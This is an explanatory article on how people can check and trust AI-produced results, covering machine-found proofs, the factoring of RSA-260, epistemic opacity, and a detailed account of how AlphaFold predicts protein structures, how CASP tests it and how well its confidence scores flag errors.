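# AI results beyond human capacity, and how far machine reasoning can be trusted

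## What does it mean for a problem to be beyond human capacity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that no person could have worked out unaided. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Other programs learn from decades of past observations to forecast the weather, and climate emulators imitate a physical climate model or the observed atmosphere using little computing power. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's language model Claude (a program that generates text). Scientists, governments and other mathematicians have good reasons to use such results, but most of them cannot retrace the steps by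 which the machines reached those results.

"Beyond human capacity" can mean that people cannot find an answer, cannot check a proposed answer, or cannot understand why it holds. A person can have one of these inabilities without the others. Someone who has forgotten a safe's combination cannot find it, but can check any suggestion by trying the door. A pupil can accept every line of an algebraic proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but not see why it is true until a teacher draws the numbers as L-shaped borders around a growing square.

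Until recently, mathematicians had little need to separate finding a proof from checking it and understanding it, because whoever found a proof had usually done all three. Tao (2026) separates them in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Wrong solutions would count towards that goal, so mathematicians must also require that someone verify them. But a machine might then generate a long proof, and another program verify it, without anybody understanding it, including the person who typed the request. So Tao adds that people should be able to explain the result, and then that other mathematicians should absorb it into their own work and eventually into textbooks. He points out that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős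 already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and that some of the submitters say they are not qualified to check what they sent in.

### Factoring: hard to find, easy to check

The obvious way to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The twenty-third prime, 83, works because 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone who is told the answer can confirm it with a single multiplication.

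The gap grows much wider with larger numbers. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a set of public challenges that cryptographers posed to gauge the security of RSA, a widely used encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring. Dividing it by one prime after another would take more than 10^127 attempts, more than any computer could ever complete. The general number field sieve, a far better method, collects a very large number of numerical relations and combines them to find the factors. Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, used it to factor RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computation produced about 13.85 billion relations and took some 4,900 days of graphics processor time across many machines, worth about $414,000. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the software.

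The blog post *New RSA number factored* prints RSA-260 and its two 130-digit factors in full, so a reader can check the result by multiplication. The last four digits are easy to check by hand, because they depend only on the last four digits of each factor. The factors end in 0581 and 8379, and 581 × 8,379 = 4,868,199, so the product must end in 8199, as RSA-260 does. This check would catch most errors but not all. Multiplying the factors in full would catch any error. That requires 130 × 130 = 16,900 single-digit multiplications, which would take a few days on paper and far less than a second on a laptop.

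That multiplication does not rely on Lu's honesty, the quality of his code or the competence of the AI agents. If the software had contained a serious error, the product would have come out wrong. The multiplication is therefore an *independent check*, a test of a result that does not depend on the system that produced it. It lets a reader accept the answer without having to trust the person who supplied it.

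Factoring is hard by every published method, but nobody has proved that a fast method for ordinary computers cannot exist. Also in September 2026, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored a somewhat larger number, RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits (bits) to RSA-260's 862. This took about 30 years of processor time, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026). The recommended minimum for encryption keys is 2,048 bits, and *New RSA number factored* puts the effort of breaking one at roughly ten billion times that for RSA-260. In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), found nothing to support them. A laboratory with such a method could convince doubters by publishing the factors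 of a 2,048-bit challenge number, without revealing the method.

### How problems exceed people

People can't factor large numbers because there are too many possibilities to search. Finding proofs is similar. A computer could in principle try every possible proof until it found the right one, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls this "usually hopelessly slow". Answers to search problems are the easiest kind for people to check, because an answer may be short even when the search for it was very long.

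Another difficulty arises when a claim covers a great many cases and all of them must hold. A person testing one case a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to test a billion. Unlike factoring a number, this kind of computation produces no short answer that people can check, only a report that the program went through every case and found no exception. The first proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, and mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept it. To check such a result, people must repeat the work or find a reason why the program could not have missed anything.

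An argument may also be too long for a person to read. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading it once would take sixteen years. But Alpöge published it as a *formal proof*, which is written in a language so strict that a computer can check every step against fixed logical rules.

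Time is the obstacle to checking a projection of the climate in 2100. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain can check the prediction tomorrow, and after a few years has thousands of results. A projection for 2100 has only one outcome, and people planning sea walls and reservoirs need the projection decades before then. Scientists can compare a model with the climate of the past, which is the usual way to validate a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) notes that this method is limited because researchers tend to turn to simulations where observations are sparse.

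The table compares five kinds of result. It includes a language model's written argument because generative AI is what Tao calls "ungrounded". Developers optimise such systems for output that looks satisfactory, and an argument that looks satisfactory can still be wrong.

| Result | Who can find it | Who can check it | Who understands why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein's structure | AlphaFold quickly, laboratories slowly | Laboratories, by experiment, one protein at a time | Biochemists in part; the prediction comes without an account of how the protein folds |
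| Tomorrow's weather | Physical and learned forecasting models | Anyone, a day later | Meteorologists know the physics; nobody can fully follow a learned model's route to its forecast |
| The climate of 2100 | Physical climate models and emulators give projections | Nobody before 2100, except indirectly | Climate scientists, for the main mechanisms |
| A machine-checked proof | A mathematician with an AI system, or the system alone | A proof-checking program | Sometimes nobody yet |
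| A language model's written argument | The model | Readers who know the subject well enough | Readers may follow the text, which need not reflect how the model reached its answer |

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard term for a process that people cannot follow, *epistemically opaque*, in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he distinguished a weaker sense from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

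In the weaker sense, whether something is opaque depends on the person and the time. A tax calculation may be opaque to me today and clear after an evening studying the rules. No amount of study removes essential opacity, the stronger sense. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they involve so many operations, at such speed, that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand them. No single member of a large scientific collaboration understands everything either, but the members have divided up work that people can do. Humphreys thinks the opacity of computation has a very different source.

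Much depends on which steps count as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention, and that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it. In the factoring of RSA-260, no human could follow the billions of relations that Lu's processors collected, so the computation is about as opaque as any could be. But someone who has multiplied the factors together no longer needs any of those steps to believe that the factors are right. Opacity is a serious obstacle to belief when no independent check replaces the missing steps.

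Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. He argues that the large number of computations is one source of opacity, but that opacity is better understood as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. The AI systems in the table support his view, because even the steps that a person can inspect explain very little.

Most of these systems are *neural networks*. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe them as layers of simple units that pass numbers forward, with a *weight* on each connection that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next. *Training* automatically adjusts these millions or even trillions of weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer can read off any single weight, but it corresponds to no physical quantity such as temperature or pressure.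 Developers therefore judge a network mostly by its results. In a *held-out test*, they score it on examples kept out of training, so that it cannot succeed by having memorised the answers. They may also examine its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilful, for example by announcing the long-run average chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Both kinds of test can mislead under *distribution shift*, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was trained on. Buijsman and Durán give the example of a network trained to stand in for part of a climate model. It scored well on its test set but failed when sea-surface temperatures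 rose more than 4 degrees Celsius, beyond anything in its training data. A test set from the same range of temperatures as the training data could not have revealed the fault.

### Relying and trusting

Good test results give people grounds to rely on a system, but trust involves more than reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Trusting an agent also means expecting it to treat one's interests, or a promise, as a reason to act well. A climber, for example, relies on the rope and trusts the partner who holds it. If the rope snaps, the climber was wrong about the equipment, but if the partner lets go to answer the phone, the climber may fairly resent being let down by someone who had taken on a responsibility.

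Philosophers of simulation disagree about what a computer's output should be compared to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. Ramón Alvarado treats simulations as instruments, so users should ask how they were engineered and calibrated, as they would with a microscope. Beisbart, in earlier work, compares them to our senses and to other people's testimony, which we may reasonably accept without first collecting evidence that they work. John Symons and Alvarado reply that accepting output in this way suits computer-assisted proofs better than simulations. A program that carries out mathematical steps gives its result the same kind of support as doing them on paper, whereas a simulation also uses approximations and empirical assumptions that need their own evidence. Language models make the choice harder because their output reads like a person's testimony,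 so readers can come to trust it when they have grounds only to rely on it, or no grounds for either.

Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can evaluate "computationally based scientific methods that transcend our own abilities". An individual user must ask what can justify a belief they cannot check. The question barely arises for a proposed factorization of RSA-260, since anyone can check it by multiplying the factors. An official who has to set the height of a sea wall from a projection for 2100 has no such check and must rely on the model's past record, the physics built into it, or the judgement of specialists, who cannot check the outcome either.

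## How does AlphaFold predict protein structures, and how was it tested?

Given enough time and money, a laboratory can check any one of AlphaFold's predictions by measuring the protein's shape, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of the climate in 2100. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each link a *residue* and the order of the links the protein's *sequence*, which they can read cheaply from DNA. In a cell, most of these chains fold into a compact shape, and the protein's *structure* is the arrangement of its atoms in that shape.

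Much of what a protein does depends on its structure. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its folded chain has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape allows the iron to pick up oxygen and release it when the muscle needs it.

To measure a protein's structure, biologists usually purify the protein, crystallize it and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. They can also freeze the molecules and photograph them with an electron microscope. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that measuring a single structure takes months to years. By then, laboratories had measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, but billions of protein sequences were known.

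A computer can't close that gap by trying every shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 residues could take about 10^300 shapes. Even if each residue had only three possible positions, a chain of 100 would have 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need more than 10^28 years to try them all. Many real proteins fold within seconds, so they can't be trying shapes at random, and Levinthal concluded that they must follow some kind of pathway. Simulating that pathway from the laws of physics takes too much computing for most proteins, and small errors in the modelled forces can lead to the wrong shape.

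### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2, the version that Jumper and colleagues describe, is a neural network trained on measured structures. It doesn't try every shape or simulate the folding, and it relies heavily on evolutionary evidence from related proteins. The program starts by searching databases for sequences that resemble the target protein's. One database covers about 2.2 billion sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater. Related proteins in different organisms descend from a common ancestor and tend to keep much the same shape, even after many of their residues have changed. The program lines up the sequences in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain.

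The alignment contains hints about which residues touch. If residues 20 and 85 lie side by side in the folded protein, a mutation that puts a bulkier residue at position 20 may spoil the fold unless another puts a smaller one at position 85. Natural selection tends to remove organisms with only one of the two changes, so the two positions change together across many species. This is only a hint, because two positions that don't touch each other may also change together if both touch a third.

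Biologists had used such correlations for years. DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in a prediction contest in 2018. It used a neural network to estimate the distances between residues from the alignment. As *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains, a separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those estimates. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict the positions of the atoms from the alignment, so training can improve every stage together.

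The larger part of that network is the *Evoformer*, which works on two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment. The other has an entry for each pair of residues in the target protein (90,000 entries for a chain of 300) and records how the two residues relate in space. The Evoformer updates both tables in each of 48 successive blocks, which have separate weights. Each block combines the entries in every pair of alignment columns, row by row, and adds the result to the pair table, so positions that change together affect the estimated geometry. The pair table also influences a step called *attention*, in which the network calculates how much each position in the alignment should draw on every other position. A likely contact between two residues therefore affects how the network processes the alignment in the next block.

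The entries in the pair table must also be consistent with one another, because the distances have to fit in three-dimensional space. Biochemists measure these distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. The developers did not program this rule into the network, but updating the entries this way makes the rule easier for the network to learn.

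The *structure module* then places the atoms. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* describes how all the triangles begin at the same point, facing the same way, and are moved and turned over eight rounds of calculation. During these rounds, the module may pull neighbouring residues apart, even though a chemical bond joins them in the real protein. Jumper and colleagues allowed this so that the module could adjust every part of the chain at once. Small networks set the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds, but this does not make the predicted structure more accurate.

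The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the whole process, which the developers call *recycling*. To see how a prediction develops, they trained a separate structure module to read out a structure after each of the 48 blocks. With four passes through the network, this gave 192 snapshots per protein. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the network had the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces many times before settling on a structure. These snapshots should not be taken as stages in the protein's folding, because the network learned from finished structures and had no data on how the chains reach them.

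The developers set all of AlphaFold's weights by training it on structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. For each example, the training program lined up one residue of the prediction with the same residue in the measured structure and calculated how far each atom was from its measured position. It repeated this for every residue and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. It also hid or altered some entries in the sequence alignment and trained the network to restore them. This taught the network how positions change together, without anyone having to choose a formula.

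To get more examples than the archive could provide, the developers used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measured structures. Accuracy on measured structures improved considerably, although learning from predictions could have reinforced the first network's mistakes. The finished program takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein, not counting the search for related sequences.

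Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences, and that having more than about 100 brought little gain. They suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, add that AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well with no alignment at all, so it has probably also learned some general rules about how chains fold.

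### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Few proteins work alone; they bind to one another, to DNA and RNA, and to small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2 handles only proteins, and its structure module relies on features that all amino acids share. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a version that predicts the structure of complexes containing nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank.

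The new version uses the alignment less. Four blocks process it and pass what they extract to the pair table. The program then discards the alignment, and a simpler network with 48 blocks, the *pairformer*, updates the pair table.

A *diffusion module* replaces the structure module. To train it, the developers took measured structures, shifted the atoms by random amounts and had the network predict their true positions. It learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small shifts and the overall shape from large ones. To predict a new structure, the program starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement, guided by the pair table. The module works for any kind of molecule because it handles individual atoms and needs no special description of an amino acid.

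A different random starting cloud can give a different answer, and each answer looks precise in its details even where the network has little basis for it. This is a problem for the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose loops, which biologists recognise as a sign of uncertainty, but the diffusion module tended to produce compact, unfounded structures that looked convincing. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 learned to draw loose loops too.

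DeepMind initially kept AlphaFold 3's weights confidential and now releases them at its discretion for some non-commercial uses. Understanding AI describes a rival project, OpenFold, that publishes its models, code and training data. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that DeepMind has since broken up the team, but that the prediction server remains available and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the team's work.

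### A test in which nobody knows the answers

The strongest evidence for AlphaFold comes from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. CASP (2026) describes the procedure for its latest round. Laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure give its sequence to the organisers, who release it to the competitors. The competitors submit their models before the measured structure becomes public, which makes CASP a *blind test*. Assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then score the models against the measured structures, which are the *ground truth*.

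A blind test is stricter than the held-out tests developers run themselves. In a held-out test, the developers already have the answers, and if they try many versions of a program and keep the one that scores best, its score will overstate its accuracy. CASP competitors can't choose a version this way because they don't have the answers while they are building their programs.

CASP14, the round held in 2020, compared 146 entries. On its 87 protein domains (parts of a chain that fold as a unit), AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. Jumper and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.85 to 1.16 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.7 to 4.0 Å for the next best group, so chance in the selection of proteins is unlikely to explain the gap.

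The measure behind these figures is the *root-mean-square deviation*. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can. It then finds the distance *d* between the predicted and measured positions of one particular carbon atom in each of the *n* residues, and calculates

√((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*).

Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. If 99 residues are each off by 0.5 Å and one is off by 20 Å, the result is about 2.1 Å, although nearly all the model is excellent. Jumper and colleagues therefore left out the worst 5 per cent of residues in each structure, which are often places where the experimental measurement is doubtful. They acknowledge that this sometimes hides real mistakes. In a protein of 300 residues, it omits 15, which could include the ones a drug has to fit. The CASP14 figure is also calculated for each domain separately,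 so it does not count errors in how domains fit together.

After the contest, the developers tested AlphaFold 2 on whole protein chains from structures that the Protein Data Bank had released after the program's training cutoff. For 3,144 chains without a close relative among the training structures, the median error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than in CASP14, at least partly because the program can predict the domains of a chain well but arrange them wrongly. The developers ran this test themselves on public structures, so it was not blind, but it covered far more proteins than CASP could. The results also gave little sign that the program had merely memorised its training examples.

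### What later contests found

In the 2022 round, CASP15, competitors adapted AlphaFold 2 to groups of proteins bound together (*complexes*), and accuracy rose enormously. CASP16 followed in 2024, with more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups. The organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), reports almost no further improvement on single proteins. The organisers think most predictions already agree with the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. Yuan and colleagues, who assessed the single proteins, found that the best models had the correct overall fold for all of them.

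Results for other tasks were less impressive. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the assessors' paper, calls protein complexes an "unsolved challenge". The table lists its findings alongside those of the organisers and of Yuan and colleagues.

| Task in CASP16 | Result | Where predictions did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Every fold right; most models about as close as measurement allows | Large proteins, shortened chains, and loops that change shape on binding |
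| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of targets to high accuracy | Antibodies bound to their targets |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 placed roughly half to within about 1 Å | Individual outliers; other research finds much worse results for new kinds of complex |
| RNA | Poor, and no better than older methods | Molecules with no known structure to copy from |
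| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | High accuracy on a previously unknown shape for one of ten targets | Shapes with no similar example in the archive |

AlphaFold has difficulty predicting how an antibody binds its target because the two have no shared evolutionary history, so an alignment has no paired changes to show where they touch. RNA is probably hard to predict because the Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to train on. The organisers judged AlphaFold 3 to be only a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2.

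As predictions get closer to the measurements, a disagreement may also come from an error in the measurement. In CASP16, the predicted models helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. Yuan and colleagues describe a viral protein in which most programs predicted a tidy coil where the laboratory had found a flexible loop. They suspect that the protein takes both shapes, but nobody has yet done the experiment that would settle it.

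CASP's sample is also limited to proteins that a laboratory chose to study and managed to measure, so the contest can't directly test a program on proteins that are too hard to measure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that CASP16 included very few proteins with only a handful of known relatives, the kind on which AlphaFold 2's developers had found it least accurate.

The organisers designed CASP17, the 2026 round, around such weaknesses. They asked laboratories for antibody complexes, proteins with few known relatives, very large proteins and molecules with several shapes. Submissions closed in September, and the results were due just before a conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announced that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won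 several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the structures they produce. The report is based on information from the supercomputing centre and gives rankings but no accuracy figures. A team can come first even if every entry is poor, so the rankings don't show whether antibody complexes have become easier to predict.

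General-purpose language models have not replaced these specialised programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, claims that the company's latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks tested, but are clearly weak at predicting a complete structure.

### How AlphaFold estimates its own errors

A biologist can't judge the prediction for one particular protein from a median over 87 domains, so AlphaFold attaches two estimates of error to every structure. One is *pLDDT* (predicted local distance difference test), a score from 0 to 100 for the local structure around each residue.

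The test compares the distances between a residue and its neighbours in the prediction with those in the measured structure. It calculates the percentage of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and the score is the average of the four percentages. For example, if a residue has 20 neighbours and the prediction gets 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four thresholds, the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, and the residue scores 77.5.

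During training, the measured structure is available, so the training program can calculate the real score for every residue. A small network learns to predict that score from the numbers the structure module produces. A new protein has no measured structure, so the user gets only the predicted score, called pLDDT. By convention, biologists treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one between 70 and 90 as good enough to trust the path of the backbone. They take a score below 50 as a sign that the predicted shape is unreliable, often because that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

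Since pLDDT concerns only a residue's surroundings, it can be high throughout a protein whose two halves are in the wrong places relative to each other. *Predicted aligned error*, or *PAE*, helps to detect this. For any two residues, it estimates how many ångströms the second would be from its true position if one lined up the predicted and real structures on the first. The user sees it as a square grid with a cell for every pair. If a protein has two domains, and the error is low within each domain's block of the grid but high in the cells that link the two, the user can rely on the shape of each domain but not on how AlphaFold has arranged them.

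The network calculates PAE from the pair table and learns it in the same way, from errors measured during training. This was harder for AlphaFold 3 because it is trained on one step of noise removal at a time, which doesn't produce a complete structure whose errors the program could measure. Abramson and colleagues therefore ran a shortened version of the whole prediction process during training, only to teach the network to estimate its errors.

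Jumper and colleagues checked pLDDT against real accuracy on 10,795 chains released after the training data ended. The straight line that best fitted the results was

real score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with an average pLDDT of 90 would therefore have an actual accuracy score of about 88.6, and one at 70 about 68.6. The confidence score is very well calibrated on average, but individual chains scatter around the line. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in actual accuracy (0.76 squared).

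CASP16 tested AlphaFold's confidence scores independently of the company. The organisers gave competitors about 8,000 AlphaFold models of each protein and asked them to pick the most accurate. On 24 proteins where the models differed widely, the model AlphaFold 2 was most confident in typically scored about 0.02 below the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models picked by the best methods from other groups scored about 0.05 below. AlphaFold's confidence is therefore better than any outside method at ranking models of a single protein, though some of its confident predictions are still wrong.

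### Two hundred million predictions

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions in the free AlphaFold Database. That is about 2,000 times the roughly 100,000 different proteins whose structures laboratories had measured by 2021. Yuan and colleagues note that the database left out viral proteins, which are often hard to predict. Until recently it also showed only single proteins, but The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including DeepMind and the chip maker Nvidia has added almost two million complexes, chosen for their high confidence scores.

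Laboratories will never measure more than a tiny share of these structures, so for nearly every entry, users can judge the prediction only by AlphaFold's record on other proteins and its confidence scores. Crystallographers often have a further check because they use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, and a badly wrong prediction will usually fail to fit the data.

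### In what sense is the problem solved?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The Nobel committee credited them with solving the 50-year-old problem of predicting proteins' structures. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, had called the same problem "largely solved" in 2020. The task has a definite input, a protein's sequence, and a definite output, the shape that a laboratory would find. The CASP results support both verdicts for single proteins with enough known relatives.

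Biologists also use the phrase "protein folding problem" for Levinthal's question of how a chain finds its shape so quickly. AlphaFold does not answer this question. It predicts the finished structure, but not which parts fold first or what forces pull them together. Biologists therefore can't tell from the structure alone why a mutation makes a protein fold too slowly or clump together while folding.

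The task is also defined as if each protein had only one shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues trace this assumption to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's original statement of the problem, and point out that many proteins switch between several working shapes, while others have long stretches with no settled shape. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure" (the PDB is the Protein Data Bank). It therefore predicts the shape that laboratories tend to find, which is often the one a biologist wants. If laboratories have usually measured a family of proteins with a molecule of haem (the iron-containing group in myoglobin) attached, AlphaFold will tend to predict the shape that goes with haem, even though the user has entered only the sequence, and the protein may have a different shape when haem is absent.

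Knowing a protein's structure is also not enough to tell what the protein does. CASP16 tested one part of this by asking competitors to predict how tightly various drug-like molecules would bind to a protein, which largely determines whether a molecule is useful as a drug. The best predictions put the molecules in only roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.42 (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance). The predictions did not improve when the organisers then gave competitors the measured structures of the molecules bound to the protein.

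## When is AlphaFold wrong, and does its confidence score show it?

For most entries in the AlphaFold Database, a biologist's main warning of an error is a low pLDDT or a high PAE. Agarwal and McShan find in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction* that these scores often do indicate errors, but that AlphaFold also gives high confidence scores to some regions it gets wrong. It can predict a protein's backbone correctly but orient the side chains incorrectly, and neither score makes this obvious.

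### Low scores

In AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, only 36 per cent of residues have a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90, and 42 per cent score below 70, as Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues note in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). Many of the low-scoring residues probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape.

In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed AlphaFold2's predictions for human proteins and found that low-scoring regions vary greatly in quality. For residues with a pLDDT below 70, their program counts contacts with distant parts of the chain, because a folded protein is tightly packed, and looks for bond angles and other geometry that real proteins rarely have.

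Regions that fail both tests loop widely through empty space, and Williams and colleagues call them *barbed wire*. Their coordinates have no predictive value. The links between neighbouring residues are too distorted to be physically possible, so the predicted shape can't even be one of the many that a floppy chain passes through. Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold made no real prediction here and just strung the residues together to fill the gap between the parts it could predict.

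*Near-predictive* regions pass both tests, and their low score can be a false alarm. AlphaFold gave low and very low scores to two parts of a human protein complex that helps cells start making proteins, yet both predictions closely match the shapes that biologists measured by electron microscopy. It is hard to tell how common such false alarms are, because few of these regions have a measured structure to compare. Williams and colleagues found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 of these proteins had a measured structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. Some near-predictive regions may fold only when they bind a partner, which would make them hard to measure.

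*Pseudostructure* has acceptable geometry but touches almost nothing else in the protein. It can easily mislead because viewing software draws much of it as helices and strands, although it has few of the hydrogen bonds that hold real ones together. Discarding everything that scores below 50 removes most barbed wire, but pseudostructure occurs at every score from 20 to 70. To tell it from near-predictive regions, users have to check the packing as well as the score.

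These categories apply to AlphaFold 2, which produced the predictions in the public database. Williams and colleagues think AlphaFold 3 may score near-predictive regions higher, but may predict false folded structure where AlphaFold 2 produced barbed wire.

### Confident errors

Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data to find errors that its confidence score doesn't reveal. An X-ray experiment on a crystal yields an *electron density map*, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are concentrated, and a biologist then fits atoms into it. A published structure is therefore partly an interpretation, and some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold's prediction might be more accurate where it differed from the published structure.

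Terwilliger and colleagues tested this with 102 density maps that they calculated without using the published structures. They used AlphaFold's predictions to help produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published structures still fitted the maps much better. Their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, so most of the disagreements were AlphaFold's errors.

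Even two measurements of the same protein normally differ a little, because its molecules can pack differently in different crystals, which slightly changes their shape. Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 such pairs of crystal structures and found that the positions of matching residues typically differed by 0.3 Å. Where AlphaFold's pLDDT was above 90, its predictions typically differed from the published structure by 0.6 Å, which is twice as much but still very accurate.

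A minority of errors are much larger than the typical one. About 10 per cent of the residues with a pLDDT above 90 were more than 2 Å from their measured position, which is longer than a bond between two carbon atoms. Two crystals of the same protein differed by that much at 5 per cent of residues. The table applies the error rates to an imaginary protein of 300 residues with the same mix of high and low scores as the proteins in the study.

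| pLDDT | Typical (median) error | Share off by more than 2 Å | Residues in the example | Expected number off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% | 258 | 26 |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% | 30 | 7 |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% | 6 | 2 |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% | 6 | 5 |

The score is informative, since a residue in the bottom row is nearly eight times as likely to be badly wrong as one in the top row. But because most residues are in the top row, so are most of the errors. A biologist who kept only the 258 residues with a pLDDT above 90 would still have 26 of the 40 or so badly placed ones, and pLDDT would give little help in finding them. About 13 of 258 residues would differ by this much between a pair of crystals, so perhaps half of the 26 reflect ordinary variation in the protein's shape.

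Individual proteins will differ from this average. If AlphaFold misplaces a whole domain, every residue in it is in the wrong position, so one prediction may contain a hundred bad residues and another almost none. The sample also consists of proteins that formed good crystals, and 86 per cent of their residues scored above 90, a much higher share than in human proteins generally.

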